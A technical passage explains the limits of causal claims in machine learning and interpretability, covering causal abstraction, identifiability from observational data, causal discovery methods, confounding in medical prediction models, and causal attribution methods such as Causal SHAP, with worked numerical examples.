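The definition of causal abstraction does not limit the reversible function to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- it is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite texts;
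- the activations in each layer are different for every input;
- every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly why this works. If a layer's activations are different for every input, a flexible function can identify that one set comes from 1, 2, 3 and the other from 4, 5, 6. It can then compute 9 + 3 itself and produce activations that make the later layers output 12. The same method would work for x + (y + z). Because the function has done the arithmetic, the swap provides no evidence of how the network does it.

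Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences about one person giving something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. With a flexible function, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent for models of every size while their weights were still random. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, and the two smallest never learned it. The experiment therefore goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

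In another test, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The trained network was more than 99 per cent accurate. Even when the network's weights were random, a flexible function gave interchange accuracy above 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

The obvious response is to restrict the function to linear maps, such as rotations. With linear maps, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model came close to perfect interchange accuracy only once it was fully trained, and the accuracy rose roughly in step with its performance on the task. This suggests that linear maps detect something the model learned in training. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that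 they too can learn part of the task, and the unused neuron described above passed every test with a linear map. There is also evidence that networks store some concepts in nonlinear ways, which a linear map would miss.

Testing the map on new kinds of input may be a better safeguard. The flexible function did well on new sentences with familiar names, but its accuracy was low when all the names in the test sentences were absent from the training data. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting and suggest that generalisation should be central to this kind of analysis. For the adding network, this would mean learning the map on small numbers and testing it on large ones.

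### What researchers claim for their results

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers about the insides of models use stronger language than their evidence supports. For each of 186 claims from 50 papers, they compared the level of evidence, from association to counterfactuals, with the level that the wording suggests. For example, predicting sentiment accurately from activations is evidence of association, but they treated "the model encodes sentiment" as a counterfactual claim. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent could be read as stronger than the evidence. Most of these were one level too strong, typically because the paper described a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour.

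This percentage is quite uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the original annotations with human oversight, and seven language models then classified the same claims again. Their figures ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, and Opus 4.5 gave 42 per cent when it worked from a fixed prompt. The seven models' agreement on how strong the wording was came to 0.56, where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. People checked 43 claims against the original papers, and 84 per cent needed no correction. The annotation also treated hedged claims, such as "may encode", like unhedged ones. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase like "the circuit", the result fell to 47 per cent.

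A more basic problem is that the coding of individual words is inconsistent. In the instructions for the annotators, "encodes" marks a counterfactual claim, but in the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers, "X encodes Y" is an example of a claim about association. Interchange interventions count as interventional evidence in the instructions and as counterfactual evidence in the checklist. Coding the claims by the checklist could remove many of the gaps. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures the risk of misreading and is not evidence that the findings are unreliable.

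In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026), Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions that would make causal claims follow from the evidence. They list three for activation patching: the chosen parts must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate pathways that are normally idle, and the measured output must capture the behaviour of interest. For interchange interventions, the search must find a real alignment and not a statistical artefact.

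None of the ten papers in the main audit had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Eight used a measure of success, such as faithfulness or interchange accuracy, wholly or partly in place of stated assumptions. A high score on such a measure is not enough, because the network with the unused neuron has perfect interchange accuracy and the causal conclusion is still wrong.

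A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers made the same substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders. But the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had a section on assumptions. The audit of ten papers is better evidence on this point, even though one person coded them all and they were not a random sample.

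Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. Their example is sparse autoencoders trained on a network's activations. Earlier work had treated the learned features as the network's basic units, but Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. If the earlier papers had stated this assumption, readers would have known what to check. Lin and Liu accept that authors might respond with boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that a specific result could contradict.

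### Rerunning the same input

Joshi and colleagues write in their abstract that counterfactual claims about a model's output for the same prompt are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". That is normally true of counterfactual claims about people, since the patient who ate 60 g cannot relive the same morning without breakfast. It is much harder to defend when the claims are about a network whose weights are available.

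Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we want to know whether it would have answered "Rome" if the activations in its fifth layer had been those from "The Colosseum is in". Abduction has to recover the noise, which in a deterministic network is just the prompt we already have. Action overwrites the fifth layer's activations, and prediction runs the remaining layers. The output is the exact counterfactual answer rather than an estimate. Vig and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that researchers can produce a network's output under any intervention they like, so they don't face the usual obstacle that nobody can observe the same person under two treatments.

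Joshi and colleagues argue that patching performs the action step of a counterfactual but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction. They ask what else about the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led to "Paris". But the network's code is a structural model, and in a deterministic run only the prompt and the weights affect the answer. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that such a test on a single prompt can show that an intervention would have made the model refuse a harmful request.

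Randomness makes the procedure slightly harder. Chatbots usually choose each word at random according to the predicted probabilities, so the noise includes the random numbers, and a rerun has to use the same ones. Two sampling programs can choose words with the same probabilities but still turn the same random number into different words after an intervention. Data alone could not distinguish them, as with the two SCMs in Plečko and colleagues' example, but whoever runs the chatbot can look up which program it uses. Outsiders who see only the chatbot's answers cannot look this up or overwrite an activation, so they cannot verify many of these counterfactuals.

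The claim is also more convincing for counterfactuals about concepts. Suppose someone wants to know whether a sentiment classifier would have called a review negative if it had represented the soup as bad. Before rerunning the classifier, a researcher has to decide which activations represent the soup's quality and whether the representation of the chef's skill should change too. Different alignments can give different answers, and rerunning the network computes each answer exactly but doesn't show which alignment is right. In the adding network, overwriting H with 9 gives a definite output, but a researcher can treat it as the output "if x + y had been 9" only if H represents x + y.

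## What observational data leave undetermined

Anyone with a neural network's code can look up its equations and rerun them. But for the process that produced the training data, an analyst usually has only a record of what happened, and many SCMs can produce the same record.

### One dataset, several causes

Suppose two measurements, X and Y, are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. The table gives three SCMs that produce these data. The noise terms and the hidden cause H are independent and standard normal.

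| What causes what | Equation for X | Equation for Y | Average Y when we see X = 1 | Average Y under do(X = 1) | Average X under do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X = U_X | Y = 0.8X + 0.6U_Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Y causes X | X = 0.8Y + 0.6U_X | Y = U_Y | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| H causes both | X = √0.8 H + √0.2 U_X | Y = √0.8 H + √0.2 U_Y | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The means, variances and correlation determine a joint normal distribution, so the three SCMs agree on every observational probability, and more observational data would not distinguish them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) points out that regressing Y on X and regressing X on Y give the same coefficient and fit such data equally well.

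The best prediction model is f(x) = 0.8x in all three cases, so methods that explain f from its inputs alone give the same explanation each time. That explanation is always correct about f, but it is correct about the effect of X on Y only in the first case.

The data do not even limit the size of the effect. If X affects Y and the two also share a hidden cause, we could have

X = √0.8 H + √0.2 U_X and Y = −0.2X + √1.25 H + √0.11 U_Y.

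The variances are still 1 and the correlation is still 0.8, but raising X by 1 now lowers Y by 0.2. Other coefficients would give any effect we like, positive or negative.

### The same experiments, different patients

Setting X in an experiment would distinguish the first SCM in the table from the other two, and setting Y would distinguish those two from each other. But experiments can still leave questions about individuals unanswered, as with Plečko and colleagues' two SCMs for the score W. In a slight variation on a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, X is 1 if a patient gets the treatment and Y is 1 if the patient survives. X and the noise U are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Y = U in one SCM, and Y = X xor U in the other.

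| U | Y = U, untreated | Y = U, treated | Y = X xor U, untreated | Y = X xor U, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dies | dies | dies | survives |
| 1 | survives | survives | survives | dies |

Under both SCMs, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones survive, both in the records and in a perfect randomised trial. If Y = U, a patient who was treated and died has U = 0 and would have died without the treatment too. If Y = X xor U, the same patient has U = 1 and would have survived without it. The probability that the treatment killed this patient is therefore 0 under the first SCM and 1 under the second.

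The treatment could also save a share ε of patients, kill an equal share and make no difference to the rest. Any ε from 0 to ½ gives the same trial results.

### What the hierarchy theorem proves

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues states that, for almost every SCM and any two levels of the hierarchy, there is another SCM with the same observed variables that matches it at the lower level but not at the higher one.

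"Almost every" here means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible SCMs has zero probability of having a collapse. Some SCMs do have one. For example, if X is a fair coin and Y = X, observation and experiment together determine every counterfactual, because Y has no noise of its own that could differ between two SCMs. The output of a deterministic program is similar, so rerunning a network can resolve a question that a clinical trial cannot.

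Observational data alone never determine the effects of every intervention, even when the variables are independent. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, two fair coin flips, U₁ and U₂, describe each patient. Doctors treat a patient only if the flips match. Patients with U₁ = 1 survive regardless, and the treatment would save those with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, but they never get it because their flips differ. In the records, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive, but three-quarters of all patients would survive if everyone were treated.

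Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, which guarantees only that some higher-level question cannot be answered from the lower-level data. A particular question may still be answerable. For example, the trial above shows the average effect of the treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues also stress that assumptions, such as a known causal graph, can make up for missing data. And real mechanisms are not random draws from a smooth distribution, so "almost every" does not measure how often scientists will meet an exception.

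*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that no assumption strong enough to give every counterfactual from experimental results is verifiable, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment. A hypothesis is verifiable if some series of tests keeps the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed bound and, when it is true, accepts it with a probability that approaches one as the data grow. The result holds even if the time order of the variables is known.

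Observational data cannot prove that X completely determines Y. One exception would refute this assumption, but no number of confirming cases can rule out a very small amount of noise. An investigator can still have good reasons for the assumption, but they have to come from outside the statistics, such as from physics or from reading a program's code.

### Graphs that fit the same data

Observational data contain some information about the causal graph. If X affects Y only through Z, as in X → Z → Y, then X and Y are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same Z. The graphs X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y imply the same pattern. In the collider X → Z ← Y, X and Y are uncorrelated overall but correlated among cases with the same Z.

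Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and together they form a Markov equivalence class. The first three graphs above form one class and the collider forms another. Without further assumptions, a method that relies on independence tests can at best find the right class.

Models in the same class can imply very different effects of an intervention. Suppose X is a fair coin, Z copies X with a 10 per cent chance of error, and Y copies Z with the same chance of error. Then setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the copying runs from Y to Z to X instead, the observational data have the same distribution, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability at 0.5. Bareinboim and colleagues use this pair, with general error rates, to show that conditional independences are not enough for causal reasoning.

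Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, describes how a standard search works. It has three steps:

1. Connect every pair of variables, then remove the line between any two that are independent, either by themselves or once certain other variables are fixed.
2. Wherever A and C both have a line to B but not to each other, make B a collider if A and C became independent without fixing B.
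3. Add any further arrowheads needed to avoid creating colliders that the tests have ruled out.

The breakfast example is a favourable case. The glucose reading is a collider, so no other graph is in the same equivalence class, and the search can find the arrows C → G ← Y. If the clinic had not recorded breakfast, only glucose and diabetes would remain, and no independence test could show which causes the other.

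Even this success depends on two assumptions. One is that no hidden variable is a common cause of the recorded ones. The other, called faithfulness, is that independences in the data come from missing arrows and not from effects that happen to cancel. The clinic's model f violates faithfulness because breakfast's direct and indirect effects on the score cancel. A search using only data on breakfast and the score would return a graph in which neither influences the other, directly or indirectly. For a fixed graph, violations of faithfulness have probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random. But the coefficients of f come from training, which made them cancel because that gives the best predictions.

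Other programs score how well each candidate graph reproduces the data and always return a single complete graph, which hides the ambiguity without removing it. Buijsman reports that one such program, which uses neural networks, found a true arrow in 54 of 100 runs on the same data and the reverse arrow in 35. It included the same false arrow in 95 of the runs.

### Hidden factors

So far, the variables have been in the data, and only the arrows between them have been uncertain. For images and sound, the causes of interest, such as an object's size or a speaker's identity, are usually not columns in a dataset. Many researchers hoped to use a network to recover these factors from unlabelled examples by searching for a few independent quantities that generate the data.

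*On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that assuming the hidden factors are independent does not by itself determine them. If the function that mixes the factors into the data can take any form, there are always infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes an absurd consequence. For any two variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first, so any observed variable could be taken as one of the hidden factors.

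For the variables with correlation 0.8, (Y − 0.8X)/0.6 is independent of X, so we can treat it and X as the two factors behind the data. We could also use Y and (X − 0.8Y)/0.6, which are independent too. These pairs are the noise terms of the first two SCMs in the table at the start of the section, so finding the factors is the same problem here as finding the direction of causation.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) extended the argument to modern generative networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if changing one real factor changes only one of its numbers. They proved that, for any set of two or more independent factors z with a probability density, infinitely many reversible functions turn z into new factors ẑ that have the same distribution but each depend on every old factor.

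For example, suppose a program draws circles from two independent standard normal numbers, s₁ for size and s₂ for brightness. Define

t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

The variables t₁ and t₂ are also independent and standard normal. A second program could draw t₁ and t₂, convert them back into size and brightness, and produce pictures with the same distribution. But changing t₁ alone would alter both size and brightness. If a network's two numbers match s₁ and s₂, they are therefore entangled with respect to the second program. We cannot tell from any collection of pictures which program made the pictures.

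Real data might still have some structure that a well-chosen method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. A method's random starting point and settings affected the results more than the choice of method did. Some networks separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without the true labels. They also found no evidence that better separation let a network learn later tasks from fewer examples.

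This limits what an analyst can claim when explaining a prediction in terms of learned features. The analyst can measure exactly how changing a feature affects f, but the feature may still be a mixture of several causes in the world. Labels, recordings over time and other information can narrow the possibilities.

### Asthma and hospital markers

Two well-known cases from medicine show what happens when people act on a model whose data do not determine the causes. In the mid-1990s, a US research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same records produced a rule that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying.

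Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their predicted low risk would have removed the care that kept their risk low. The team decided against using the neural networks on patients, since the networks had probably learned the same pattern and nobody could tell what else they had learned.

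Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature, and added terms for some pairs of features. Asthma again appeared protective in the model, but this time doctors could see the term and remove or change it. The model's accuracy was close to that of the best opaque methods.

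Inspecting the asthma term does not show what should replace it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 per cent of patients without asthma die, compared with 8 per cent of patients with asthma, who all get intensive care. One SCM that fits these records implies that 20 per cent of the patients with asthma would die if they stayed at home, and another implies 5 per cent. Because none of them did stay at home, the records cannot show which SCM is right. Doctors who correct the term use medical knowledge that the data do not contain.

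In the second case, John Zech and colleagues trained networks in 2018 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several US hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new images from these two sources, a network trained on both gave a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it 93 per cent of the time. On images from a third hospital system, this fell to 82 per cent.

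Separate networks could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have achieved about 86 per cent in predicting pneumonia on the combined images. Maps of the influential pixels highlighted, among other things, the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right. The hospital is a confounder because it influences both the marker's appearance and the proportion of patients with pneumonia. The marker therefore predicts the disease without causing it or being caused by it.

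In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that they too relied on features such as text markers. The networks performed worse at new hospitals. In both studies, the maps were useful because they correctly showed what the network used, but a person who knew what the marker was had to recognise that it was irrelevant to the disease.

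### Do causal features travel better?

These failures suggest predicting an outcome only from its causes. The three SCMs with correlation 0.8 show why. The rule 0.8x initially has an average squared error of 0.36 in all of them. Suppose someone then sets X at random, with the same mean and variance as before. The error stays at 0.36 in the SCM where X causes Y, but rises to 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 in the other two, which is worse than always predicting 0.

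In the general theory, a model based on the direct causes of the outcome likewise has the smallest worst-case error over all interventions on the features, provided the features include all of those causes and the mechanism that produces the outcome never changes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether relying on causes helps in practice. They used 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several domains, meaning different groups or places. They trained models on some domains and tested them on another.

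For each task, they consulted research on the subject and sorted the features by their causal relation to the target. In the diabetes task, where the domains were racial groups, they counted education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causes. They labeled obesity and diet "arguably causal" because a diagnosis can also change how people live. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease, among other features, as anti-causal, meaning that they are effects of diabetes.

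In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the old and new domains, allowing for statistical error. The drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for causal features, and in seven tasks it was significantly larger. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

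Part of this result could reflect how much information each model had. The strictly causal set contained 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in hospital, and in seven tasks the models trained on such sets did little more than predict the most common outcome. The arguably causal sets were much larger, but in 15 of the 16 tasks models trained on them lost about as much accuracy between domains as models trained on all features, so even including the arguable causes brought no clear gain in stability.

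*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that many non-causal features in these datasets are stable across domains, while the relationship between some causal features and the outcome changes. On this view, the conditions of the theory did not hold, so the study did not test whether causal predictors generalise better under them. Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They do not dispute the theorem but doubt that its assumptions are realistic for such data. They compare their results with a familiar experience in social science, where smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California.

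In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. A hospital that starts sending patients with asthma home is making such a shift, and Nastl and Hardt say causal methods may be useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital. For ordinary differences between groups or regions, their evidence supports using all the features, but it does not establish what would happen after someone intervenes.

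### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what must be true of an agent that copes with interventions. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to maximise some measure of success, including a classifier choosing a label.

Their proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. In the breakfast example, suppose an agent has to bet on whether a random person has diabetes, without seeing any test results. The probability is 0.15, so it bets on "no". Suppose we then tell the agent that, with probability q, we will intervene to give the person diabetes. The probability becomes q + 0.15(1 − q), which passes one half at q ≈ 0.41. If we see the agent switch its bet at that point, we can calculate the original 0.15 from q.

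We can then repeat the test while setting the person's glucose to 140. A good agent still switches at 0.41, which shows that glucose does not cause diabetes in this SCM. An agent that confused seeing a reading of 140 with setting it would use a probability of 0.61 and bet on "yes" from the start. It would win 15 per cent of its bets when q is zero, instead of 85 per cent.

The general theorem covers interventions that change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing it or shifting it by a constant, and random mixtures of these. If we know the agent's best decision under every such mixture, we can recover the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the agent's success. Like the hierarchy theorem, this theorem holds in almost all cases. It fails, for example, if a variable changes only the spread of the outcome and never the best decision.

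A real agent will not be perfect, so Richens and Everitt define its regret δ as the amount by which its expected success falls short of the best possible. If the regret is small under every intervention, we can recover an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to δ, though weak arrows may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to keep regret low. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden binary variables, they recovered the models from the agents' decisions and made more errors when regret was higher.

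The proof requires that the agent's decision does not change the environment that determines its success. This condition holds for prediction tasks but excludes agents such as a robot that moves objects around. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, extends the result to agents "even under mediation", which is the excluded case.

The theorem is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's results. Their models faced a few naturally occurring changes, whereas the theorem assumes an agent that makes good decisions under every intervention in a very large family and knows which intervention has taken place. A model can do well in a new region without meeting that standard. The theorem shows only that someone could reconstruct the causal model by observing enough of the agent's decisions. It doesn't show where in a network the causal knowledge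 is, or that an attribution method would find it.

The theorem also does not explain how an agent could acquire this knowledge, and the three SCMs with correlation 0.8 show that one set of observational data is not enough. If it is known that someone will set X to x, the best prediction of Y is still 0.8x in the SCM where X causes Y, but 0 in the other two. The training data are the same in all three, so any rule learned from them alone will be wrong in at least one.

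## Assumptions, experiments and prior knowledge that narrow the answer

To choose between SCMs that fit the same data, an analyst needs further assumptions or evidence, such as a causal graph, an assumption about the noise or the result of an experiment. The conclusion then depends on whether these are correct, which the analyst often cannot check with the original data.

### Adjusting for a known confounder

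An analyst who knows the causal graph can work out which variables to hold fixed when estimating the effect of X on Y. The backdoor formula is

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z),

where the sum runs over the values of Z, which may be one variable or several. The formula compares cases with the same Z, then weights each comparison by how common that value is in the whole population. It is correct if Z contains no effect of X and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Z blocks a path by including a variable on it that is not a collider. A collider blocks its path by itself, as long as Z leaves out the collider and its effects.

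In the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors choose whom to treat by blood pressure. The path to block is drug ← blood pressure ← resistance → survival. Blood pressure lies on this path, so adjusting for it is enough to block the path, even if nobody measured resistance.

| Blood pressure | Share of all patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
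| Not high | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

The formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25 with the drug and 0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.307 ≈ 0.40 without it. These are the true figures, whereas those in the raw records were 0.74 and 0.32.

If the doctors had also judged resistance by something they did not record, such as how ill a patient looked, there would be a second path and the adjusted figures would be wrong, even though the records would look normal. The formula also requires treated and untreated cases for every value of Z, so it could not have helped with the asthma patients, who all went to intensive care.

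When no such Z is available, Pearl's 1995 do-calculus provides three rules for rewriting interventional probabilities as observational ones. Researchers proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, so if they cannot remove the do from an expression, the graph and observational data do not identify the effect.

### Learning the graph from independences and noise

When the graph is unknown, a program can search for it in the data. The standard search by independence tests is the PC algorithm, whose steps Buijsman describes and which is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Suppose X, Y and Z are normally distributed with variance 1, and the correlations are 0.8 between X and Z, 0.8 between Z and Y, and 0.64 between X and Y.

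All three pairs are correlated, so the algorithm keeps every line after the first round of tests. With Z fixed, the remaining correlation between X and Y is (0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0, so the algorithm removes the line between them. Z is not a collider, because X and Y became independent only with Z fixed. Nothing else determines the direction of the two remaining lines.

The output is X — Z — Y, which stands for three graphs. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 0.64 if the graph is X → Z → Y and has no effect in the other two. If the investigator knows that X happened before Z, the first arrow must be X → Z. The second must then be Z → Y, since otherwise Z would be a collider. The effect is therefore 0.64.

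With limited data, a weak dependence can look like independence, so the algorithm may wrongly delete a line and then get the directions of other lines wrong. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, ran three search programs, including a version of PC, on data simulated from 26 published networks of 8 to 70 variables. With 10,000 rows per dataset, the programs together found 80 per cent of the true arrows and got the direction right for 77 per cent of those. Real data, with hidden confounders and measurement errors, would be harder.

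An assumption about the noise can identify a causal direction that independence tests miss. LiNGAM, a method Shohei Shimizu and colleagues published in 2006, assumes linear equations, no hidden confounders, and independent noise that is not normally distributed. Take Y = 0.8X + 0.6U, where X and U are fair coins with values 1 and −1. The correlation between X and Y is again 0.8, and the four combinations of X and U are equally likely.

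| X | Y | Y − 0.8X | X − 0.8Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.84 |
| −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.84 |
| −1 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.12 |

The third column is what remains of Y after subtracting the part that X predicts. It is 0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability whatever X is, so it is independent of X, as noise should be. The fourth column is what remains of X after subtracting the part that Y predicts. It depends on Y, because it is small when Y is far from zero and large when Y is close to zero, so X must cause Y. If the noise were normally distributed, this comparison could not show which variable is the cause.

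### Several environments and real experiments

Data from different hospitals, years or countries can also help. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, assumes that the equation for the outcome is the same in every environment while other parts of the system may change. It tests whether the outcome depends on each set of features in the same way in every environment, and keeps only the features that belong to every set that passes.

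Suppose Y = X + U and Z = Y + V, where U and V are independent with variance 1. X has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in another.

- With no features, the variance of Y is 2 in the first hospital and 5 in the second, so the empty set fails.
- With Z alone, the best prediction of Y is ⅔Z in the first hospital and ⅚Z in the second, so this set fails.
- With X alone, the best prediction is X in both, with an error variance of 1, so this set passes.
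- With X and Z, the best prediction is ½X + ½Z in both, so this set also passes.

Only X is in both sets that pass, so the method correctly returns X as a cause and leaves out Z, although Z improves the prediction. If the hospitals had been identical, every set would have passed, including the empty one, and the method would have failed safely by returning nothing. A more dangerous failure occurs when the environment changes the outcome's own equation, for example because one hospital diagnoses the disease differently.

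A randomised experiment requires much less knowledge of the system. If a coin toss decided who got the drug, comparing survival in the two groups would give the same figures as adjusting for blood pressure, and the doctors' unrecorded judgements could not distort them. The result applies to the kind of people in the trial and the treatment they received there. If some patients ignore their assignment, comparing the two groups gives the effect of being offered the drug, not of taking it. Such an experiment is impossible for many features of prediction models, such as age.

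### When a confounder may be hidden

Without an experiment or a trustworthy graph, an analyst can still calculate a range of possible answers. For an outcome that either happens or does not, the economist Charles Manski's bounds require no causal assumptions beyond a well-defined treatment. In the drug example, 29 per cent of patients took the drug, and 21.5 per cent of all patients took it and survived. The other 71 per cent did not take it, and anywhere from none to all of them might have survived if they had. If everybody had taken the drug, survival would therefore be between 21.5 per cent and 21.5 + 71 = 92.5 per cent. By the same reasoning, survival would be between 22.7 and 51.7 per cent if nobody had taken it.

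The effect of the drug is then between −30.2 and +69.8 percentage points. This range includes the true value, −15, but also zero. Without further assumptions, the range is always exactly 100 points wide and contains zero.

Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by limiting how strong a hidden confounder could be. One common measure, the E-value of Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding, asks how strong it would have to be to account for the whole association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

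E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Recorded survival was 0.741/0.320 ≈ 2.3 times as high with the drug, so E ≈ 4.1. A confounder could produce the whole association if it were 4.1 times as common among treated patients and also made survival 4.1 times as likely. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger. Resistance was 15 times as common among the treated patients, and among them it fully determined who survived. An analyst who did not know about resistance might consider such a strong confounder implausible. The E-value shows how strong a confounder would have to be, but someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether one exists.

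### Explaining a model with a learned graph

*Causal Shapley Values* and similar methods need a graph of the features, which users often do not have. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to learn it from the data first. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the PC algorithm on the features and the outcome.
2. Estimate the strength of each arrow by regression, averaging over the graphs that PC could not tell apart. Multiply the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome and add up the paths to get the feature's total effect Wᵢ.
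3. Calculate Shapley contributions with the value function of causal Shapley values, using the learned graph.
4. Multiply each feature's contributions by |Wᵢ|/Σ|Wⱼ|, then rescale the results so that they add up to f(x) − E[f(X)].

The averaging in step 2 can produce an effect that no candidate graph implies. In the example X — Z — Y, the arrow from X to Z has a strength of 0.8 in one of the three graphs, and the arrow from Z to Y has that strength in two. If the graphs count equally, the averages are 0.27 and 0.53. Their product gives an effect of X on Y of 0.14, but the true effect is either 0.64 or zero.

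Ng and colleagues tested Causal SHAP on simulated patients whose smoking and stress raise both their risk of lung cancer and their coffee drinking. An ordinary version of SHAP gave coffee an average credit of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it zero. This follows from the paper's theorem that a feature with no path to the outcome in the learned graph always gets zero credit. Zero is correct for the disease but may be wrong for the model f, which can use coffee drinking as a sign of smoking.

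In the breakfast example, PC finds the right graph, in which neither breakfast nor glucose has a path to diabetes. Every Wᵢ is therefore zero, the weights in step 4 become 0/0, and the method cannot explain a score that depends strongly on both inputs.

Step 4 also counts the strength of an effect twice. Suppose f = 2a + b, where a and b are independent causes of the outcome with strengths 2 and 1, and each feature is 1 above its average. Their ordinary credits are 2 and 1. Causal SHAP multiplies these by ⅔ and ⅓ and rescales them to 2.4 and 0.6, so a gets four times as much credit as b although its effect is only twice as large.

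On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and measured how quickly the predictions improved. Causal SHAP scored 0.859 and 0.627, and the best competing method on each dataset scored 0.859 and 0.626. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. The test also favors rankings that put useful predictors first, whether or not those predictors are causes.

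An error in the graph can do more damage than the choice between such methods. If PC deletes the only path from a real cause, that cause gets no credit. Michiels and colleagues measured this effect for their method, Causal Integrated Gradients, on simulated gene data. They corrupted arrows among the genes that drive the cells' development, then scored how well the method found the true drivers. With the correct graph, the score was 97.8.

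| Arrows changed | Falsely added | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 96.4 | 93.3 | 78.6 |
| 50% | 95.4 | 89.5 | 61.8 |
| 75% | 93.9 | 70.4 | 50.7 |

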